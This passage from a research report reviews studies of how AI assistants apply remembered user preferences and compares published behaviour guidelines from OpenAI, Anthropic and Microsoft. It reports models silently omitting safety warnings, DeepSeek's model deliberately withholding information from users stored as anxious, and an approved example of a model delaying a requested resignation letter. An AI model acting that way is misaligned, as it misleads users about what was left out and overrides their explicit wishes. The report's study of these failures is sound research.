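| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

For Gemini and Claude, one instruction removed most of the problem with few drawbacks, probably because letters to banks and courts follow conventions that are common in the models' training data. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not help in the same way, because it made models apply more preferences of both kinds.

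Everyday circumstances give fewer clues. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair keeps the stored preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn in the second.

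Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations when it had four to choose from. When it had to write its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Across the eight models, both written replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and the models used the preference both times in 71% to 92%. These figures exclude replies that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another if she has company.

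A stricter prompt reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of the preference from 11.5% to 3.6% when the model chose from a list, but Lu and colleagues found that prompts had less effect on written answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) also found, in a longer test of preferences about how an assistant should behave, that memory kept in files led models to apply preferences in the wrong contexts.

### Knowing, deciding and writing

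A model that misuses a preference may have failed at any of three stages. It may fail to identify the preference as unsuitable, identify it as unsuitable but still decide to apply it, or decide correctly but then write an answer that contradicts its decision. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* tested each stage in four openly available models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using preferences from BenchPreS and RPEval.

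The models did well when the researchers asked them only whether to apply or suppress each preference. Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should suppress. But when the researchers asked it only to write the letters, another model scored how much they reflected those same preferences at an average of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers tested whether the models lost this knowledge when they had to write. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity. The probes could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences when the task was to write an answer. A probe trained on the labelling task also worked on the writing task, which suggests that the models represent the distinction similarly in both.

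The researchers had the models label each preference and then answer in the same reply, to separate deciding from writing. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often made a wrong decision and followed it than made a correct one and contradicted it. Ministral-3-8B, a small Mistral model, suppressed 84% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer.

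They then looked at the probabilities behind each label. The decision score compares the model's probabilities for its two possible labels:

$$s=\log P(\text{Apply})-\log P(\text{Suppress}).$$

A score of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and a positive score means the label for applying the preference is more likely. The researchers measured the score under three sets of instructions, none of which required the model to write anything before choosing a label. The first asked only for labels. The second asked the model to add the fixed phrase "Task completed." afterwards, and the third asked it to add a personalised answer. Asking for the fixed phrase had little effect or moved scores towards suppressing the preference, while asking for a personalised answer moved them towards applying it in every combination of model and dataset.

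The size of the shift, $\lambda$, is the average change for the two kinds of preference:

$$\lambda=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A^{G}-\mu_A^{D})+(\mu_S^{G}-\mu_S^{D})\right].$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the mean score for preferences the model should apply, and $\mu_S$ is the mean score for those it should suppress. The letter $G$ marks instructions that ask for an answer, and $D$ marks those that ask only for labels.

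Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to applying an unsuitable preference, so its score is $s=\log(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$. In one of the tests, the shift for the 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral was 1.45. Adding this shift raises the score to 0.06, a probability of about 52%, so the model now applies the preference. The shift has the same effect as lowering the threshold for applying a preference from 50% to about 19%.

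Suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones, by about as much as before. The researchers could therefore correct the decisions by estimating $\lambda$ on a separate fifth of the cases and subtracting it from each score. On BenchPreS, this raised Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct suppression from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%.

The correction sometimes improved the answers only slightly. For preferences stated outright in RPEval, it reduced unsuitable personalisation by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a 10-point scale in three models and did not change Gemma's score.

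Subtracting a number also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many developers don't have. A simpler remedy is to ask for the decision in a separate request and then give the model its own labels when it writes. On BenchPreS, the answers reflected unsuitable preferences to these degrees, again out of 10:

| Model | Answer only | Decision and answer together | Decision in a separate request |
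|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Writing down the decision first removed most of the problem for Gemma and Qwen, but the smaller models needed the separate request. On RPEval's explicit preferences, the score with a separate request was still between 4.5 and 5.2, partly because the models wrongly labelled about a fifth to a quarter of the unsuitable preferences even when labelling was their only task.

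RPEval also has a version in which the user only implies her preferences in conversation. When the models simply answered, they used unsuitable preferences less when these were implied (scores of 6.2 to 7.3) than when they were explicit (8.1 to 8.9). They also used suitable preferences less. The models may have given inferred preferences less weight or just missed some of them.

### A request for short answers

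An assistant can also apply a stated preference more broadly than the user meant. Suppose someone whose power is out asks where to put her generator to keep it out of the rain. The assistant remembers that she has an attached garage and prefers short, simple answers. It should still warn her about carbon monoxide, because a preference for short answers is not a request to leave out safety warnings.

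Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions of this sort. Each had two or three critical points that an answer should include. The only difference between the first two columns below is one remembered line about short, simple answers. The last column covers 20 decisions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane, and gives the share of answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off:

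| Model | Critical point missing, no style preference | Critical point missing, short answers preferred | Decided for the user, short answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Without the preference, the models decided for the user in at most 3% of answers. With it, between 78% and 96% of the answers that omitted a critical point didn't indicate that anything was missing. A user who notices an answer in the wrong language can correct it, but she can't object to a missing warning if she doesn't know it was left out.

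Most of the omissions happened because the answers were shorter. Gemini's median answer length fell from 482 words to 38. But short answers can include warnings. Gemini's 23-word answer in the generator case included the warning that the generator should be at least 20 feet from the house.

The models also recorded passing remarks as general traits. In one experiment, the user asked for help with a task such as organising a garage and made an unrelated remark that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of cases. Their later answers on other subjects missed critical points 3 to 14 percentage points more often than answers with no such note. The remark may not have been the main cause, because only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points, compared with the same chat without it.

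DeepSeek's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. It included an explicit decision to withhold some information because of the user in 61% to 78% of cases when the model's memory described her as anxious, compared with 1% when the memory did not mention anxiety. Given the choice, she might have asked for the information in plainer words.

Assistants can also save a preference from text someone else wrote, which is a good reason to record the source of each memory and let users see it.

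Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version of the task, in which the user had both traits in memory and also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit anything that could change the user's decision, and to mention when details were missing. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the missing content didn't come back. The second remedy had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, and then include them in a simple answer. The share of answers that missed a critical point changed as follows:

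| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Listing the points first is similar to the separate decision in the over-personalization study. In both cases, the model makes a judgment before it starts writing a personalised answer, so the writing can't influence that judgment.

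It is unclear whether the omissions hurt anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in memory. This may be because the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, unlike a person who doesn't know that generators produce carbon monoxide.

### Preferences that events have overtaken

A memory can also become outdated without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says she cycles to work every day and mentions months later that she has broken her leg. An assistant that still recommends cycling has remembered that she cycles but failed to connect this with her injury.

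They wrote 400 such cases, hid them in long conversation histories, and asked three questions about each. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second wrongly assumed that it did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, that mentioned neither the cycling nor the leg. The best model they tested got 55.2% of the questions right. Models often found the newer information but did not act on it, and tended to accept the false assumption in the second question.

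Some of the conclusions the test requires are debatable. In one case, a user who has settled in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in her boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that she has moved away, though she might be on holiday. The evidence from the broken leg is clearer, but the injury only stops her cycling temporarily. The assistant would do better to record that she can't cycle for now than to delete the preference and have to learn it again once she recovers.

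*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested models on preferences about the style of answers. It used six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. During those months, events such as a new job changed what a user wanted, but the user didn't restate the preference. For each of 4,245 questions, a model had to pick from five replies the one that best suited the user's current preferences. If a preference had changed, one of the five replies matched the old preference.

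The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing. When models answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they chose the outdated option more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected if they had picked evenly among the four wrong options. They made this error even when they didn't have to search a long history, choosing the outdated option in 48% of their wrong answers when the relevant preference was at most two weeks old.

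The low scores exaggerate how badly models handle change. On average, models scored 26.0% on changed preferences and 28.9% on unchanged ones, so something other than change caused most of the difficulty. The researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which removed questions whose obvious answer was correct. A model that ignored the history could therefore easily score below 20%, which makes random guessing a misleading baseline. A looser filter raised the average score by 11.9 points.

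People also found the questions hard. When three annotators answered each one, their majority choice was correct 56% to 64% of the time. In the published example, a restaurant owner liked storytelling when she needed comfort after a breakup, but is supposed to prefer step-by-step plans after deciding to run for city council. The night before a debate, she asks for a quick confidence boost. The reply that counts as a step-by-step plan tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a slogan to repeat, so a model or a person could reasonably choose the story instead.

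### Requests that conflict with earlier ones

In other cases, a new request doesn't fit an earlier one. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) describes a user who asks for a trip for his wife and children that avoids crowds, then later asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He may have found a babysitter or overlooked the children's bedtime.

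The researchers gave 16 models 60 conversations with conflicts like this and checked whether their answers acknowledged the conflict. The models did so 19.79% of the time on average, and the best models 31.67%; mostly, they just carried out the new request. When the researchers instead asked them to classify each message as normal, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, the models identified an average of 25% of the conflicts. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 30% when answering but identified only 12% when classifying, so being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other.

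The models' behaviour here seems to be the reverse of what happened in the other two tests, where they kept the old preference too long. This time they dropped an earlier requirement as soon as the user made a new request. The models may be acting on the user's latest explicit words about the matter at hand, which would explain both patterns. They stick with the earlier statement about cycling because the broken leg isn't explicitly about commuting, and they add the jazz show to the plan because it is explicitly about the trip.

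Acting on the latest request is often right, because a user can change his mind. Failing to notice a conflict with an earlier request is mainly a problem when the user may have overlooked it himself. The assistant could add the jazz show and mention that it runs past the children's bedtime. That would follow his latest request without discarding the earlier one.

Wang and colleagues propose having a separate model check for conflicts before the assistant answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 artificial examples. It scored 79.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, compared with 72.3 for the best general-purpose model. Part of this advantage may come from training on the researchers' own definition of a conflict, which the test also uses.

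### Invented users and researchers' labels

Nearly all of these experiments use invented people, and a researcher or another model decides what those people want. This lets researchers change one line of memory and measure the effect, which would be difficult with real users. But BenchPreS would count a funny letter to a bank as a mistake even if a real user wanted it to be funny.

Yoon and colleagues reduced this problem by including only preferences whose suitability was clear, so their results don't measure how well models handle doubtful cases. Feng and colleagues included more varied preferences, and they acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists. Their annotators initially agreed on 92% of the labels.

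The tests also provide little information about how much it bothers people when an assistant applies an unsuitable preference. A user who finds an unsuitable joke in a draft letter might laugh and delete it, but could be seriously harmed if the assistant sent the letter automatically. A score that counts each of these as one error can't be used to set an override threshold, because the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is.

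Most tests don't directly compare a preference that the user stated with one that the system inferred. A typical memory entry records that a user likes jokes, but not whether she asked for them or the assistant noticed her laughing. Cahyono came closest by testing two versions of a memory of the user's anxiety, one that she had stated and one that the model had noted after a passing remark. Depending on the model, the stated version raised the share of answers that missed a critical point by 3 to 12 percentage points, and the inferred version by 3 to 14. But the two memories were worded differently and measured against different baselines, so the comparison can't show how much the source matters. A better test would give the assistant the same preference twice, once as the user's instruction and once as its own guess, and then have the user ask for something that conflicts with it.

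Tests on simulated users may also overstate how well an assistant works for real users. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a system for tracking changing preferences. Its developers first tested it on histories they had generated themselves, then on another team's simulated users and on the conversations of forty real people, who each completed four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The system still did better than the alternatives, but its advantage shrank each time.

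## How published guidance for assistants ranks explicit and implicit wishes

In the experiments on memory, researchers decided which preferences an assistant should apply. Companies that build assistants have to decide this for their own products, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both companies let their models use context to interpret a request, but neither gives them general permission to replace the request with a guess.

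These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, and actual behaviour can differ. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its target is usually up to about three months ahead of the present, and that its models do not yet fully match it.

### OpenAI's five levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns a level of authority to every instruction a model might receive. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level. The October 2025 version has five levels, from highest to lowest:

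| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, fixed for every conversation | Don't give instructions for making weapons |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age | Use only the preset voice that the user or developer selected |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on the model, plus some OpenAI defaults | Answer only in metric units |
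| User | The person using the product, plus some OpenAI defaults | Don't lie |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults for matters such as style | Sound professional |

Quoted text, web pages and the output of other software have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information.

OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance about teenagers in both updates but no change to the levels.

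A developer's instruction can override a user's wish even when the user states it clearly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should give the distance in kilometres and mention that it can't answer in miles. OpenAI counts leaving out that remark as a violation, because it would mislead the user about why she didn't get the answer in miles.

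### Defaults that a hint can change

Many of OpenAI's own instructions are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. What it takes to change a default depends on its level. A hint is enough for a guideline, and OpenAI lists "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" as possible sources. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implied that swearing is fine. Changing a user-level default takes an explicit instruction:

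| A hint is enough to change | Only an explicit instruction can change |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | Telling the truth |
| Length and thoroughness | Taking an objective point of view |
| Warmth and humour | Not flattering the user |
| When to ask clarifying questions | Avoiding factual errors |
| Formatting | Not insulting people |

OpenAI says people need to be able to rely on a model's truthfulness and objectivity, so these shouldn't change unless someone asks. Suppose a user has seemed discouraged all week. The model may reasonably use a gentler tone when she shows it her business plan, but it shouldn't call a weak plan strong. She can still ask for a one-sided pep talk, since she would then know it was one-sided.

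The boundary is less clear in some cases. Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so a hint could in principle lead the model to stop doing it. But a guess presented as fact can mislead someone as badly as a lie. The rule against lying partly covers this, because it also requires the model to clarify uncertainty where needed.

When a hint changes one of these defaults, the model is inferring a preference the user hadn't stated. The distinction between guidelines and user-level defaults therefore doesn't settle what the model should do when a hint conflicts with the user's own words.

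### Whether explicit wishes outrank implicit ones

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarised the February 2025 version as ranking explicit instructions above implicit ones within the same level of authority, and then later instructions above earlier ones. In the October 2025 version, only the preference for later instructions is a general rule. The distinction between explicit and implicit instructions determines who can change OpenAI's defaults, as it already did in the April version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

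A guess still ranks below a request, because only instructions the traveller has written in her messages compete within the user level. Her location in Berlin isn't an instruction, so it can't override her request for English merely because the software detected it later. If she types "answer this one in German", that overrides her earlier request.

A later message can also make an earlier instruction irrelevant by changing the context, as when the marathon runner mentioned that she had finished her race. When it is hard to tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible, taking into account how much time has passed between messages. For example, the model would assume that the father who adds a late jazz show to a family trip is still travelling with his children.

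An implicit wish from a higher level of authority can override an explicit one from a lower level. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it provides recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer never prohibited other subjects, but OpenAI says the model should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the instructions. This kind of inference is useful when someone tells a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1. It is less convincing for sports news, since many developers might not mind a quick answer.

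OpenAI comes closest to allowing overrides when it lets the model set aside an instruction that looks like a mistake, such as one where the user seems to have left out the word "not". Even then, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

The rules are stricter for agents, which have to stay within a scope agreed with the user that covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it has to check with her. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even when exceeding the scope seems to be in her best interest. An agent told to book a refundable fare to London therefore couldn't buy a cheaper non-refundable one based on her past bookings. It would have to ask her, which was also the best choice in the earlier calculation.

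### A resignation letter

In one example, OpenAI gives an inferred goal considerable weight. A user writes that he is fed up with his job, is quitting tomorrow and wants help with a resignation letter. In earlier conversations, he had said that saving for a home and having a stable income were priorities. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the model points out that quitting could delay the down payment and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI labels it a violation to simply provide the letter.

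The reminder could be valuable, since he did state those goals and people sometimes resign in anger. Once he understands the concern, the model has to respect his decision, which is close to what Mill would have allowed a friend to do. But he has already made a clear request and now has to repeat it to get his letter. The model could instead write the letter and add two sentences about the down payment, since a draft commits him to nothing and withholding it gains little.

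This guidance is only a guideline, so the model can drop the reminder if he has shown, even indirectly, that he doesn't want career advice.

### Requests that leave something out

Most requests omit details, and a model that asked about all of them would be exhausting to use. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The override threshold is based on the same comparison, expressed in numbers.

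In the examples, the balance changes with the task. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester should get an answer about Rochester, New York, with an offer to switch if she meant another one. Someone who wants a Valentine's card for her husband should get a question first, because a card that says nothing about him isn't much use. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should suggest archiving them, so he can recover any it picked by mistake.

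Memory can make a clarifying question unnecessary. A user who asks for the Giants' roster could mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan. If the model remembers that the user supports San Francisco, it may give that team's roster. Otherwise, it should ask which team the user means or cover all three.

OpenAI rejects a different inference, in which a user wearing traditional dress on a video call asks for dinner recipes and the model chooses them to match the culture it infers from her clothes. In both cases the model would be filling a gap from context, but the baseball fan told it which team he follows. Here the model would have to guess the user's culture and then guess what people from that culture want to eat tonight. OpenAI calls such a suggestion presumptuous and potentially offensive, a harm that counting right and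 wrong guesses would miss.

### What a user's location may change

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* addresses location more directly. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A user in one country should therefore get the same account of a disputed election as a user in another, even if the wording differs. OpenAI linked to these principles in February 2026 from its page on OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments.

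OpenAI promises that when local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will say in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything it adds for legal reasons. This is more useful than a general notice on a settings page because users learn about the omission while reading the answer it affects.

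The promise about facts still allows the model to give different users different background. In one example in the Model Spec, a user who has said she is in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, and then whether all lives do. The model says yes to both, and adds that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase "all lives matter". A user who asks only the second question, in Korean, gets a plain yes. OpenAI explains that the first conversation made the background relevant. That seems right for most people in Seoul, but a Korean speaker in Chicago might have wanted the background too.

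The localization commitment also wouldn't help the traveller in Berlin, because it allows location to affect the language of an answer. She is protected instead by the rule that the model should follow her instructions. Developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models don't have to make the commitment, though OpenAI encourages them to.

This commitment seems to conflict with the levels of authority. OpenAI writes that customization and personalization should never override anything above a guideline, yet it lets users change user-level defaults by explicit instruction. Most likely, the commitment restricts how OpenAI and other companies change a user's answers, but not how she customizes them herself. If so, she could ask for a one-sided argument, but ChatGPT couldn't start giving her one-sided arguments just because she seemed to enjoy them.

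### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies more on judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks Claude to interpret a person's immediate request neither too literally nor too liberally, while considering the deeper goal behind it and the unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing.

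Suppose a user asks Claude to shorten a cover letter. Her immediate wish is for fewer words, and her deeper goal is to get the job. She might also have an unstated standard that the letter still sound like her. If she insists on keeping a joke that Claude thinks will hurt her chances, Claude can say so and then leave the joke in, out of respect for her autonomy.

The constitution has no fixed ranking or general formula for weighing a user's request against what Claude infers about her goals or wellbeing when the two conflict. It does set rules for some conflicts, including a short list of things Claude must never do, and it gives Anthropic, the companies that deploy Claude and users different degrees of trust.

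Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, and harder to manipulate, but says the people who write them can't foresee every case. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule when doing so does no good. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

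### Microsoft's guidelines from 2019

Designers faced these questions before assistants could hold long conversations. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington, offers 18 recommendations for products that use AI. Eric Horvitz, whose thresholds for acting and asking are described earlier in this report, coauthored it. The team refined the list partly by having 49 designers look for examples in 20 existing products.

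Several of the recommendations concern inferred preferences. A product should learn from what people do, but adapt cautiously and avoid disruptive changes. It should make unwanted actions easy to dismiss and correct, explain why it did what it did, and do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. People should also have general controls over what the product monitors and how it behaves.

These recommendations are for product designers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly describe how a model should respond. Amershi and colleagues don't rank a control above a conflicting habit. If a user turns off humour and then laughs at every joke, a product that learns from behaviour would tell more jokes, while one that respects the control would tell none. The recommendation to adapt cautiously suggests leaving the control alone, but designers would have to reach that conclusion themselves.

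The guidelines also cover lasting user controls, which the companies' documents mostly leave to the product. Even a model that follows a user's preferences can't give her a lasting off switch if the app doesn't have one. YouTube's viewers needed a language setting and Instagram's users needed a feed that stayed selected, and changing a model's behavior could not have provided either.

### A short answer about a generator

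The user who prefers short answers and asks where to keep her generator dry is a useful test case for all three documents, because she could die of carbon monoxide poisoning if the answer doesn't warn her about it.

Under the Model Spec, the user's standing request for brevity overrides OpenAI's default on thoroughness, which is only a guideline. But the rule against lying also prohibits deliberately withholding information that would materially change her understanding, and only an explicit instruction can change that rule. Asking for brevity isn't explicitly asking the model to hide a danger. A root-level rule, which users can't override, also requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm. The model should therefore give her a short answer that includes the warning.

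Claude should reach the same answer for different reasons. She asked for few words, but her deeper goal is to have electricity without being poisoned, and she obviously expects the answer to be safe to follow, even though she didn't say so. Respecting her autonomy means keeping the answer short. Anthropic also requires Claude to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the company deploying it.

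The 2019 guidelines would support learning that she likes short answers and letting her change the setting, but they don't determine what the answer should contain. They also recommend showing information relevant to the user's current task, which arguably includes the warning. Still, a designer could follow every recommendation about controls and build an assistant that omits the warning.

The generator is an easy case because one sentence satisfies everyone. Suppose instead that she asks for a one-word answer on whether to move her savings into an account with a higher interest rate. "Yes" might be right about the interest but leave out a large penalty for early withdrawal. Nobody is in imminent danger, so under the Model Spec the right response depends on whether knowing about the penalty would materially change her understanding. It probably would, in which case the model should use more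 than one word. Claude would have to judge how much the penalty matters to her, which depends on whether she might need the money soon.

### An illustrative rule

A company that wanted a more definite rule for conflicts could write one as a table. The table below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the three documents. Evidence that the user wants something other than what they asked for counts as strong once it justifies interrupting them with a question, so less evidence is enough when a mistake would be serious.

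| What the user stated | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Following it would hide or cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new request that is easy to undo | Obey | Obey and mention | Obey and mention the risk |
| A new request that is hard to undo | Obey | Ask | Ask, and explain the risk |
| A standing instruction | Obey | Ask whether it still applies | Override as far as necessary and disclose |
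| A setting she chose | Obey | Ask, and remember the answer | Override as far as necessary and disclose |
| A declared fact, such as her age | Obey | Ask her to confirm | Override, disclose and let her appeal |

The traveller on hotel wifi would get English. If she had translated every answer into German for a month, the assistant would ask about her language setting. The travel agent would ask about the fare, and the man resigning from his job would get his letter and a remark about his savings. The generator's owner would get a short answer that includes the warning. If it had to be longer than she likes, the assistant would tell her why.

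The rule allows overrides only to prevent serious harm, so the assistant will sometimes ask the user a question when acting on its guess would have been better, but the rule also protects users from an assistant that is overconfident about its guesses. A company that trusted its estimates could add overrides to the column for strong evidence, starting with cases where users would notice a mistaken override and could easily reverse it.

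The table omits requests to be held to a plan, such as the smoker's instruction to refuse her orders for cigarettes. These requests would need a separate row showing how long a cancellation takes.

### Where rules and judgment fail

Someone still has to decide which row and column a case belongs in. Suppose the generator's owner had written "keep it simple and skip the safety lecture". She might be an electrician who knows about carbon monoxide, or she might be tired of trivial warnings and not know that this one matters. Anyone applying a rule that required an explicit waiver would have to decide whether her request was one. Treating it as a waiver would put the novice in danger, while including the warning would only make the electrician read a sentence she doesn't need. But if every answer included a warning, people would stop reading them.

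An assistant using judgment could distinguish the two women if it had enough context about them. But assistants also misjudge users when they have some context. DeepSeek's model, for example, withheld information from people whose stored profiles described them as anxious, and concern for their wellbeing could have seemed like a good reason. Under a fixed rule against silent omissions, those answers would at least have been clearly wrong, whatever the reason for the omission.

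In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that even intelligent models need detailed rules, because intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make those trade-offs itself, and people would have no text to criticise or revise. OpenAI also accepts that written rules can't capture everything, and expects agents to depend increasingly on broader skills such as keeping track of what a user intends.

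The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests, since OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of its rules and Anthropic fixes some limits in advance. The choice between them matters most for mistakes that the user can't see. If an assistant misjudges how formal an email should be, she can read the draft and change it. If it wrongly decides that she would rather not hear about a withdrawal penalty, she can't see the omission, so a rule requiring the assistant to mention the penalty protects her better than its judgment about what she wants to know.

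## Training an assistant to weigh the two

A written rule changes an assistant's answers only if the model has learned to apply it. Companies train models partly with examples and partly with rewards, and the rewards can produce a balance between stated and inferred preferences that nobody chose.

### Learning from human judgments

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to further prompts, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

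Part of the score often comes from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_a$ to answer $y_b$, given the request $q$, is

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid q)=\sigma\big(R(q,y_a)-R(q,y_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. Nothing in the formula refers to the user. Suppose the marathon runner asks what to cook tonight, and the two answers are a large bowl of pasta and a light salad. The pasta follows her instruction if the race is still ahead, but not if she ran it on Sunday. A rater who sees only the question and the recipes can't tell, and will probably pick whichever sounds nicer. If 70% of raters pick the pasta, the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 higher, which is $\log(0.7/0.3)$. Training then pushes the assistant towards pasta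 for everyone, whatever they have said about a race.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most training still relies on one shared reward model, which favours the majority when people disagree. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time without seeing her profile, because nearly everyone shares many of her preferences, such as a clear structure. It attributes the remaining gap of over 20 points to personal preferences that a model can't infer from the answers alone.

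Raters who saw the user's settings and history would do better, but they would still have to guess how she would feel about each answer, so asking her is more reliable.

### Judging answers with one's own memories

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers recruited 87 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw the answers side by side, without labels, and chose the one they would rather receive.

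The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories. After they removed unreliable responses, 821 judgments remained:

| Prompt | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

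The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The third row is stronger evidence that pushing a model to personalise makes its answers worse. Preferences also varied by model. Under the ordinary prompt, people preferred memory by 48% to 37% with Claude and by 44% to 35% with GPT, but rejected it by 60% to 31% with Gemini.

One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer that used memory scheduled the first session for noon, because the user was usually most productive then. The participant thought the answer without memory was much better, but didn't explain why. One possible reason is that it was already past noon. Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting, and slightly preferred the answer that used memory to work out that "them" meant three Spider-Man films.

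Automatic judges favoured memory more than the participants did. The researchers compared them on the 291 pairs where a participant had called one answer much better:

| Judge | Agreed with the participant | Chose the answer with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | | 45.0% |
| Always choosing no memory | 55.0% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
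| The same model, not shown the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2, judging directly | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given a list of criteria | 59.6% | |
| The researchers' memory-aware model | 72.8% | |

The paper's introduction attributes the 59.6% score to the direct judge, but its detailed results attribute it to the judge with criteria. A company that trained an assistant using either of the first two automatic judges shown the memories would reward it for mentioning those memories, often against the user's wishes.

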